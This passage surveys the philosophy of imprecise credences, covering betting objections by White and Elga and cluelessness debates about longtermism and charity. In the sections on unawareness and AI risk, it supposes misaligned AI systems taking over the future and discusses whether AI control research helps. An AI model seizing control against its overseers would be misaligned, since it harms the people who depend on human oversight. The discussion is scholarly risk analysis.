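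The worst-case rule makes sense of a common pattern of choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. With the earlier urn of thirty red marbles and sixty blue or yellow ones, many people would rather have $100 on red than on yellow, but would rather have $100 on "yellow or blue" than on "red or blue". No precise credence fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than yellow and the second requires the reverse. The worst-case rule recommends both, because red is worth about $33 while yellow might be worth nothing, and "yellow or blue" is worth about $67 while "red or blue" might be worth only $33.

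E-admissibility permits these choices too, along with the opposite ones. Levi's full theory adds conditions, which depend on the person's values, for choosing among the E-admissible acts.

### White's bets on the painted coin

The second part of White's objection to imprecise credences is about betting. Suppose that, once the label in the coin game has dilated your credence in heads, someone offers you a bet that wins 1 if the coin landed heads and loses 2 if it landed tails. The bet has positive expected value under any function that gives heads more than 2/3, so E-admissibility and maximality both permit you to accept. But the coins are fair, so if you play many rounds, each with a new proposition, and accept every time, you will lose 0.5 per toss on average.

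A more conservative bettor has the opposite problem. This time you win 2 if a fair coin lands heads and lose 1 if it lands tails. Under the worst-case rule, you refuse the bet once you have seen the label, because some of your credence functions give tails a probability near 1. Sarah covers her eyes, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. She takes the bet every time and gains 0.5 per toss on average, although she has less evidence than you.

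Joyce's point that the two possible states after the toss are complementary suggests an answer. On a function that gives p a probability of 0.8, the first, unfavorable bet is worth taking if the coin shows "p", but not if it shows "not-p". No function makes the bet worth taking after both labels. Before the toss, the policy of accepting the bet whichever label shows has an expected value of minus 0.5 on every function, so all three rules forbid that policy. The liberal bettor ends up accepting the bet after either label by relying on a different function each time, one that favors the label shown.

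The conservative bettor can also do better by choosing a policy in advance. Every function values the policy of always taking the favorable bet at 0.5. Taking it only after "p" could be worth as little as minus 0.5, and never taking it is worth 0. The worst-case rule therefore requires always taking the bet, which does as well as Sarah. But once the label appears, the same rule applied to that single bet requires the conservative bettor to refuse it. So this answer works only if she keeps to a policy that her rule no longer recommends, and White can fairly ask why she should.

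### When free evidence is worth refusing

Sarah's advantage is surprising because of a theorem of I. J. Good. Good showed that you should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before you choose, if you have a single probability function, will conditionalize on what you learn and will then maximize expected utility. This is because the act that seems best now will still be available after you look, and you will switch only if another act then seems better.

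The theorem still holds for each function in the credal set. On the function that gives p a probability of 0.8, the favorable bet is worth 0.5 without the label. It is worth 1.4 after "p", so accepting is better, and minus 0.4 after "not-p", so refusing is better. The two labels are equally likely, so looking and then choosing is worth 0.7. On the function that gives p exactly 1/2, looking and not looking are both worth 0.5.

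But no single function will determine the later choice. A person who follows the worst-case rule will refuse the bet after either label and get nothing. If she foresees this, then by every function in her set it is now worth paying anything up to 0.5 to keep the label covered. Chandler notes that Teddy Seidenfeld has criticized the rule for this reason. E-admissibility doesn't force her into that position, since it permits her to accept the bet after either label, but it also permits her to refuse both times, so it doesn't guarantee that looking will do no harm.

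I think this is a real problem, though it may come from the decision rule and not from dilation alone. She avoids the label because she expects to choose in a way she now disapproves of, and dilation leads to that choice only when she combines it with such a rule.

### Elga's pair of bets

Elga's argument against imprecise credences uses two bets on H, the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. You know that you will be offered A and then immediately B, and that you won't get new evidence or change your opinion about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees you $5, so Elga holds that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

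Nobody with a precise credence will turn down both bets. If your credence in H is x, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x, which is positive when x is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10, which is positive when x is above 0.4. Every x meets at least one of these conditions.

Now suppose your credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of A then ranges from minus $5 to $12.50, and that of B from minus $7.50 to $10. If you apply E-admissibility or maximality to each bet separately, both bets are optional. You may refuse A because rain might be likely, then refuse B because rain might be unlikely, and end up with nothing.

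Levi accepted this result and denied that a rational person must rely on the same probability function in both choices. Elga quotes Seidenfeld, who mentions a definition of a coward as someone who won't bet at certain odds either on an event or against it, and replies, "I am sure that cowards may be rational." Elga admits he has no further argument for the premise and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. Chandler adds that the premise doesn't follow from the usual ban on choosing an act that is worse than another whatever happens. You decide about the bets one at a time, so you never face a choice between taking both and refusing both.

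Still, throwing away a sure $5 looks bad, and most of the replies try to avoid it. Elga considers several ways to do so, one of which is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of its range, here 0.45. But then you would have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and if the evidence is too thin to support a credence of 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support that price. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits Sarah Moss with showing that the midpoint rule is even worse than this. To illustrate, suppose exactly one of three horses will win and you have no idea which, so your credence in each runs from 0 to 1. You would value a $100 ticket on each horse at $50, and so all three at $150, even though together they pay exactly $100.

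Another proposal is that acting narrows your credence. Refusing A would leave you with a credence in rain of at least 0.6, and you would then want B. Elga objects that on this view, putting on a rain poncho could make you confident of rain, and putting on a suede jacket could make you confident that it will stay dry, even though your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

You could instead keep your credence and plan to take B if you refuse A, or judge the two refusals irrational as a sequence. Elga objects to both ideas with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She is offered B after refusing A in one situation, and offered only B in another. B's payoffs and her beliefs about rain are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in the first and leave it optional in the second. Elga also says that, to someone who doesn't mind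 breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

This reasoning helps the defender. If refusing B is permissible when Sally is offered nothing else, it must also be permissible after she has refused A, so any mistake must lie in refusing A.

### Looking ahead

Under the worst-case rule, that is where the mistake lies, provided that you think ahead. Mahtani (2016) works through the reasoning in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If you have taken A, taking B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves you with A alone, which could be worth minus $5, so you will take B. If you have refused A, B could be worth minus $7.50, so you will refuse it as well. When you decide about A, you are therefore choosing between a sure $5 and nothing, and under the rule you should take A.

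In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule against Elga. Mahtani reports that Chandler, Seidenfeld, and Bradley and Steele make the same general point. In the errata, Elga concedes that the rule escapes the argument, but points out that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. The rule does treat Sally consistently, since it requires her to refuse B whether she has refused A or was never offered it.

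Chandler shows that the reply requires you to be certain that you will choose rationally later, know your own credal set, know that your opinion about H won't change, and remember what you chose. Under these conditions, the worst-case rule never permits refusing both bets, whatever the range of your credence. If the lower end of the range is above 0.4, you will take B after refusing A. If it is 0.4 or less, the worst-case value is at most $0 for refusing A and at least $5 for taking it, so you will take A.

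E-admissibility and maximality fail even under these conditions, because they don't settle what you will do about B. Suppose you think you are equally likely to take or refuse B, whatever you do about A. A function that is certain of H values taking A at minus $2.50, the average of $5 and minus $10. It values refusing A at $7.50, the average of $15 and nothing. So you may refuse A, and then you may refuse B. (Chandler's own calculation uses a function that is certain H is false. That function actually favors taking A, but the result stands.)

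Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences can't predict their own choices in the way the reply requires. Suppose you can pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. You might buy it, but you could easily have refused on the same evidence. It is like being asked whether a large jar you saw briefly holds at least 150 sweets. You can answer, but a passing feeling might have led you to the opposite answer. Mahtani thinks that this instability is a mark of imprecise credence, and that a theory that removes it no longer describes the state of mind it was meant to defend.

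This is a good description of how most people would behave, but an imprecise credence could also show up in stable behavior. Someone who follows the worst-case rule with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 will buy the $1 ticket for less than 10 cents and sell one for more than 80 cents. At prices in between she will do neither. Her behavior is predictable, yet no precise credence would produce it, since a person with a precise credence has one price at which she switches from buying to selling. It seems harder to answer the worry that the rule fixes her two prices exactly. Elga's complaint about the $45 ticket then applies to the ends of the range, which Carr had already found arbitrary.

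Mahtani thinks the proposals about plans and sequences do better, because they can allow betting to be unstable in general and still require consistency when a person sees several choices as parts of one problem. But their supporters must then answer Elga's point about Sally.

### Acting on one probability at a time

As Lennertz explains, Moss thinks that when you decide, you must identify with one precise credence within your range and act on it. You may identify with a different one later, even if you have learned nothing new. Moss doesn't look for a rule that takes you from a credal set to a choice.

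In Moss's example, your elderly mother must move in either with you or with your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. One evening you conclude that she would be happier with you. A friend offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five of your local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the tickets. The next morning you have second thoughts. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 of your miles, and you refuse because you now expect to need the miles for visits. Accepting both trades would have left you with an extra ticket. Moss thinks you have changed your mind in a familiar and reasonable way, and would say so even if you had known that both offers were coming.

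Refusing both looks much less foolish in this example than it does with Elga's bets. Moss explains the difference by psychology. People usually can't switch from one credence to another and back in a few seconds, so someone who refuses both of Elga's bets in quick succession probably isn't acting on credences she identifies with. A drawback of this explanation is that the verdict depends on how fast a person can change her mind. Someone who could switch instantly might refuse both bets without being irrational.

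Moss says little about what identifying with a credence is. Lennertz proposes that to identify with a credence of 0.45 in rain is to *accept* that the probability of rain is 0.45, in a sense that comes from Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen. To accept something is to take it as a premise for some purpose, whether or not you believe it. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that a client is innocent. In one of Bratman's examples, the subcontractors on a building project quote price ranges, and someone plans on the assumption that each will charge the maximum.

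Without changing anyone's beliefs, acceptance can do much of what the narrowing proposal was meant to do. You could accept a probability of 0.45 for the purpose of Elga's bets, take both, and remain just as unsure about rain. You could also put on a poncho without becoming more confident of rain. Since the evidence doesn't determine which figure you accept, Elga's objection to the midpoint rule doesn't apply.

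But a person who always acts on one precise credence can't show the caution that the worst-case rule allows. She will never take the sure 4 over both gambles on H, and in any one decision about Ellsberg's urn she must treat yellow as having an exact probability. White's first bettor will also go on risking 2 to win 1 on a fair coin if she identifies in each round with a credence that favors whichever label the coin shows. To rule this out, Moss and Lennertz would need a limit on when a person may change the credence she acts on, and Moss doubts that rationality sets one.

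## Imprecise credences and the far future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in our decisions now. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that an enormous number of people could live in the future, and that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether anyone can form a reasonable credence about which acts improve the far future. Imprecise credences entered this debate mainly through work on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where time and money do the most good.

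### Simple and complex cluelessness

Every act has consequences that nobody can foresee. If you stop to help someone across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. That delay will change which children some of them conceive, and everything those children go on to do. The theory of random walks gives no reason to expect such effects to cancel out over time, a hope that Greaves considers in *Cluelessness* (2016). If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract 1 with equal probability, the total is on average about 80 away from zero, and this average distance grows with the number of effects. So nobody can know that helping will turn out for the best.

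Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Either helping or walking on might lead to the birth of a dictator in the twenty-second century, and every such story about one act has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. If you give the two stories equal credence, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value depends only on the foreseeable effects.

This reasoning uses a restricted principle of indifference, which conflicts with Joyce's view. Greaves says that if you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, and have no idea whether it is fair, your credence in heads should be 1/2. Joyce thinks your credence should be imprecise. Anyone who agrees with Joyce about the coin needs another reason to think that the remote effects of crossing the road cancel in expectation. Greaves doesn't cite Joyce's paper, though the reference list includes White's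 and Elga's attacks on imprecise credences.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators count the young children it saves from malaria. But a child who survives also adds to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children, while parents may have fewer children when they expect them to survive. Even if the population grows overall, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so no plausible principle of indifference requires treating them as equally strong.

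To explain why people feel so uncomfortable about such decisions, Greaves explores the idea that rationality requires a credal set whose functions disagree about which act has the highest expected value. Maximality permits either act, and Greaves objects that this puts the donor in the position of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good options when it could have picked either. Greaves prefers a rule on which it is indeterminate whether an act is permissible when the functions disagree about whether that act is best.

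The comparison with Buridan's ass seems unfair to maximality. If you add a little hay to one of two equal bales, that bale becomes the better choice. If the credence functions disagree widely about two charities, a small improvement to one charity won't make them agree on which is better. Maximality therefore distinguishes a tie from complex cluelessness, although it permits both options in each. Greaves also raises a more serious difficulty. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and few people are paralyzed by those decisions.

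### Mogensen's argument

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a child with a critical illness. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the nets achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. Effective altruists conclude that the nets are the better use of money. Mogensen argues from three premises that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets.

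The first premise is that, on any reasonable probability function, nearly all the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their possible effects on the far future. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change of one in ten quadrillion in the probability of extinction matters as much as saving one life.

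The second premise is that our credences about these effects should be imprecise enough that some function in the set favors Make-A-Wish. Fewer deaths from malaria could affect population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and each of these could raise or lower the risk of extinction. The third premise is maximality.

Suppose a donation to the nets saves one life, worth 1, and the functions in your set assign its effects on the far future values from minus 1,000 to 1,000. The nets are then worth between minus 999 and 1,001. Suppose the wish is worth 0.01 and, for simplicity, has no remote effects. Neither donation is better on every function, so both are permissible. This would still be true if the nets saved ten lives, since their value would run from minus 990 to 1,010. Good evidence about the cost of saving a life therefore can't support the usual ranking, because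 the value of the lives saved is too small compared with the range of values for the far future.

Mogensen expects similar results for the other charities that GiveWell recommends. The argument also doesn't clearly favor projects that aim directly at the far future, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology or AI. There is little evidence that these projects achieve their ultimate aims, and intuitive guesses have a poor record in areas where people can check them. Mogensen calls for more study but doubts that such projects will turn out to be obligatory.

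Unlike Greaves, Mogensen cites Joyce's paper, once as a source for the set model and once for the urn of symmetrically biased coins, Joyce's counterexample to White's rule about chances. Joyce rejects that rule but doesn't replace it, which leaves Mogensen's argument without an accepted theory of how wide the credal set should be. Mogensen admits that the second premise rests largely on intuition. Joyce's examples may support some imprecision about the far future, but they don't show that the set must include a function on which granting a wish does more good than distributing the nets.

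A critic could reject the first premise by giving less weight to later welfare just because it is later, but few moral philosophers accept this, and it would undermine longtermism as well. Replacing maximality doesn't help much either. With only two options, E-admissibility gives the same result, and in the example above the worst-case rule requires the wish. With more options, E-admissibility could rule the wish out if every credence function favored some other option over it. For example, a function on which the nets do harm by increasing the population might rate a family-planning charity above both the nets and the wish. Mogensen doubts that reliable alternatives of this kind exist, and even if they do, ruling out the wish wouldn't put the nets first.

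So the second premise is the most natural one for a longtermist to attack. Mogensen suspects the usual rankings are correct, but knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues for a more general conclusion. The argument concerns impartial altruism, which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, however distant. It has three premises:

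1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealized version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no reason to expect either act to have the higher expected value, or to expect the two to be equal.
3. For any two acts, our understanding is that coarse.

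It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any act to any other. Other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would remain.

The third premise relies on unawareness. There are some consequences no one has thought of, and others we know only in outline. For instance, "misaligned AI takes over" covers many futures in which AI systems with goals unlike ours gain control, and these could differ enormously in value.

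DiGiovanni objects to the obvious response of going with your best guess, on the grounds that a hunch about which act is better is one more piece of evidence. If you don't know how to weigh the evidence you already have, the hunch doesn't settle which act is better. We can trust hunches when we understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded often in similar cases, but neither is true of the far future. Having to choose doesn't help either, since you can choose without an impartial reason. In making this argument, DiGiovanni uses sets of probability functions but doesn't cite Joyce's defense of them.

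Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, consider a similar worry. Longtermists in the Middle Ages would not have thought of the scientific revolution and might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and we are probably missing considerations of similar importance. Greaves and MacAskill think we can handle this by adding a "catch-all" state for everything we haven't thought of. They accept that our estimates might change if we knew more, but say this is true of any decision under uncertainty. DiGiovanni objects that in ordinary uncertainty you can at least specify the outcomes, whereas any exact value for the catch-all would be arbitrary.

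DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, questions whether the unknown benefits and harms cancel out. In one example, someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds realizes that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones take over. This should affect their view of what else they might have missed, though it is unclear by how much. The possibilities that occur to us may also be a biased sample, since people who like to intervene may notice more of the benefits and cautious people more of the harms.

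Joyce's urn came up in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer thread. A user called RobertJones, posting for the AI model Claude, asked why we shouldn't treat unconceived possibilities like the coins in that urn. Each bias there has an equal and opposite counterpart, and the credence is exactly 1/2. The argument was that any reason to expect an imbalance would be something we had already thought of and could weigh separately.

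DiGiovanni accepted the figure of 1/2 for the urn but argued that general reasons, such as the bias in how ideas occur to us, are enough, and that we need not know of a particular imbalance among the unconceived possibilities. To decide which functions belong in the set, DiGiovanni suggested setting credences much as a Bayesian with precise credences would, and including all the candidates whenever picking one seems arbitrary. RobertJones agreed that general reasons could count, but asked whether symmetry would be right without them and whether they justify more than a limited spread.

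Joyce's example supports DiGiovanni on the first of those questions. You know that the urn contains matching pairs of coins, but you don't know that every unconceived benefit has a matching harm. For Joyce, having no reason to favor either direction isn't enough to justify a credence of 1/2. The question about a limited spread is harder. If bias could distort our estimates only by a limited amount, a strong enough case based on known effects might still hold under every function in the set.

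Participants in the same thread also disagreed about how often new considerations overturn old verdicts. Ben West asked for a clear case, and DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to eat less beef, which look much worse for animals once you realize that people may eat more small animals instead. West had known of that problem for years, and thought that recent discussions among effective altruists had mostly refined ideas already familiar in 2016. Another participant, mal_graham, replied that the movement is too young for us to learn much from its record, and pointed to the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life.

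### Work on AI risk

The disagreement is clearest in the case of AI. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that every $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, using the most cautious of three estimates of how many people the future will hold. They assume that $1 billion of this spending would lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably lasting catastrophe, by at least 0.001 percentage points. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable credal set contains a credence function on which such work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

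DiGiovanni thinks this underestimates how easily the work could backfire. The example is research on AI control, which means safeguards against harm from AI systems that may be misaligned. By one rough estimate, this research might lower the probability that misaligned AIs permanently determine the future by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1. The safeguards might work, but they might also make companies complacent. It is also unclear how a future under such AIs would compare in value with one under humans, who might be malevolent. The research does good on some combinations of these estimates and harm on others.

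DiGiovanni says the numbers are made up for illustration. They show how the research could be good under some probability functions and bad under others, but they don't establish that a reasonable credal set contains both kinds. The gap between 100 lives and 0.001 doesn't settle the question in favor of AI safety either. It leaves room for a large error about the size of the benefit, but if a function assigns harm a slightly higher probability than an equal benefit, the expected value is negative however small the effect.

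### Precise credences that may soon change

Orthodox Bayesians reply that each of us should settle on some credence and maximize expected value. Greaves concedes that this may be right. If so, cluelessness doesn't prevent us from choosing actions by their consequences, though people with the same evidence may reach opposite conclusions. In the earlier example, suppose the nets' effect on the far future is worth either 1,000 or minus 1,000. You would value the donation at 21 if your credence in the good effect were 0.51, and at minus 19 if it were 0.49. Whether you should donate then depends on a difference of 0.02, which the evidence may not justify.

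*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) offers a different way to keep precise credences. A credence is fragile if further inquiry is likely to change it. Your credence that a fair coin will land heads is 1/2, and no research is likely to change it before the toss. Your credence that the nets improve the far future might also be 1/2, but a year of study could change it a lot.

Fragility gives you a reason to investigate. Suppose a study would move your credence in the good effect from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. If you donate now, the expected value is 1. If you wait for the study, you will donate if your credence rises to 0.8, for an expected value of 601, and keep the money if it falls to 0.2. Waiting is worth 300.5 on average, before the cost of the study. Lewis thinks effective altruists have probably made a grave mistake by guessing naively at these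 questions while putting great effort into easier ones that matter less.

Lewis criticizes Greaves's and Mogensen's use of imprecise credences. Lewis's alternative, like Carr's view, allows a precise credence that you don't fully trust. But Carr focuses on doubts about whether the credence is rational, while Lewis focuses on how it might change, so Lewis's view better explains why research on the far future is worthwhile. On the imprecise view with maximality, research helps you choose only if it brings the credence functions into agreement, and because of belief inertia, a maximally imprecise credence will never narrow enough for that.

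Fragility doesn't remove the original complaint, though, because if we can't investigate a question about the far future, our credence may be quite stable and still have little evidence behind it. In DiGiovanni's account, Lewis also argues that our judgments about which acts are better are at least slightly more reliable than chance, and that this is enough to rank the acts. DiGiovanni replies that the evidence for this reliability comes from subjects like near-term forecasting, and that biases may mislead us when we think about the far future.

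### Where should the range end?

Carr's question about what fixes the endpoints of an imprecise credence applies here too. DiGiovanni admits that a set with exact boundaries is only the least bad model of a vague state of mind, but asks why anyone troubled by an arbitrary range would prefer a single number, which is even more arbitrary.

This is a fair answer when the range is very wide. If the nets' effects on the far future run from minus 500 to 500 rather than from minus 1,000 to 1,000, maximality still permits both donations. The answer is weaker when one end of the range is close to the point where the verdict changes. For example, whether AI safety work is clearly worth doing may depend on whether one pessimistic credence function belongs in the set.

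Magnus Vinding raises this problem in an essay for a 2026 competition that invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. According to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026), Vinding proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the original example, the nets have a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 1,000, so the preference for them over the wish is only about 0.001. For a project worth between minus 100 and 300, it would be about 0.5.

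This avoids a sudden change of verdict when one function disagrees, but the result still depends on the endpoints. If the nets' lowest value were minus 1,010 rather than minus 999, their midpoint would be minus 4.5 and the formula would favor the wish. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, raised the related objection that the boundaries of our credal sets are too fuzzy for us to say even how strongly we prefer an act.

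In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise credences but argues that they still rule out some acts. If an act isn't best according to any function, under standard assumptions some random choice among the other acts is better according to every function. In the earlier example, this gives you a reason to prefer tossing a coin between the two bets to taking the sure 4. If we can identify such cases in practice, DiGiovanni's conclusion that we never have a reason to prefer one act to another is too strong. Clifton liked the argument but thought that being best according to one function does little to support an act, since the act may be terrible according to another.

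Aldred and Tremlett report that none of the 76 essays significantly changed the minds of the judges, Clifton, Mogensen and DiGiovanni. Two of the three judges had published arguments for cluelessness, so this isn't strong evidence that the critiques fail.

### Bracketing

Another response is to set aside the effects you are clueless about and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, DiGiovanni, Macé and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea, called bracketing, using a model with imprecise probabilities. In the case of the nets, you might set aside the far future and act on the clear benefit to children at risk of malaria.

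There are two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers the people affected one at a time, ignores those for whom you can't tell which act is better, and adds up the effects on the others. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom you can tell which act is better overall, and follows the verdict for those groups. Suppose you have no idea whether it will rain, and choosing A over B makes these differences to three people:

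| Person | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +10 | −10 |
| Cara | −12 | +8 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

You can't tell which act is better for Ben or for Cara, so bottom-up bracketing counts only the effects on Ann and recommends A. Top-down bracketing recommends B, because you know that B is better for the group as a whole. Bottom-up bracketing here recommends an act with a worse total whatever the weather. Kollin and colleagues accept that bottom-up bracketing can violate this kind of dominance, while top-down bracketing can't.

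Both versions can produce rankings that go in a circle. In the next example, each "±10" is either 10 or minus 10, depending on a separate question about which you know nothing:

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | ±10 |
| Ben | ±10 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | ±10 | 1 |

When you compare A with B, only Ann's interests are clear, and they favor A. When you compare B with C, only Ben's are clear, and they favor B. When you compare C with A, only Cara's are clear, and they favor C. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Someone with this ranking might pay for each exchange in a series and end up with the option they started with. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices prevents this. That answers the worry about exploitation, but the ranking is still circular, which is a problem if it is supposed to show which acts are better.

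Kollin and colleagues claim that bracketing favors near-term causes over long-term ones, presumably because we are clueless about far more of the effects on distant people. Whether it does depends on how we divide up those effects. Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni, judging a competition essay that defended the bottom-up version, noted that the nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If so, bottom-up bracketing wouldn't set those people aside, and we would still be clueless about the balance of good and bad effects.

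Mogensen raised a related difficulty about how to identify those people. Our choices affect who will exist, so we could identify a future person by name or as "whoever would be there if we choose B". Which act is better for that person may depend on the description we use, and defenders of bracketing need a reason to prefer one description to the other.
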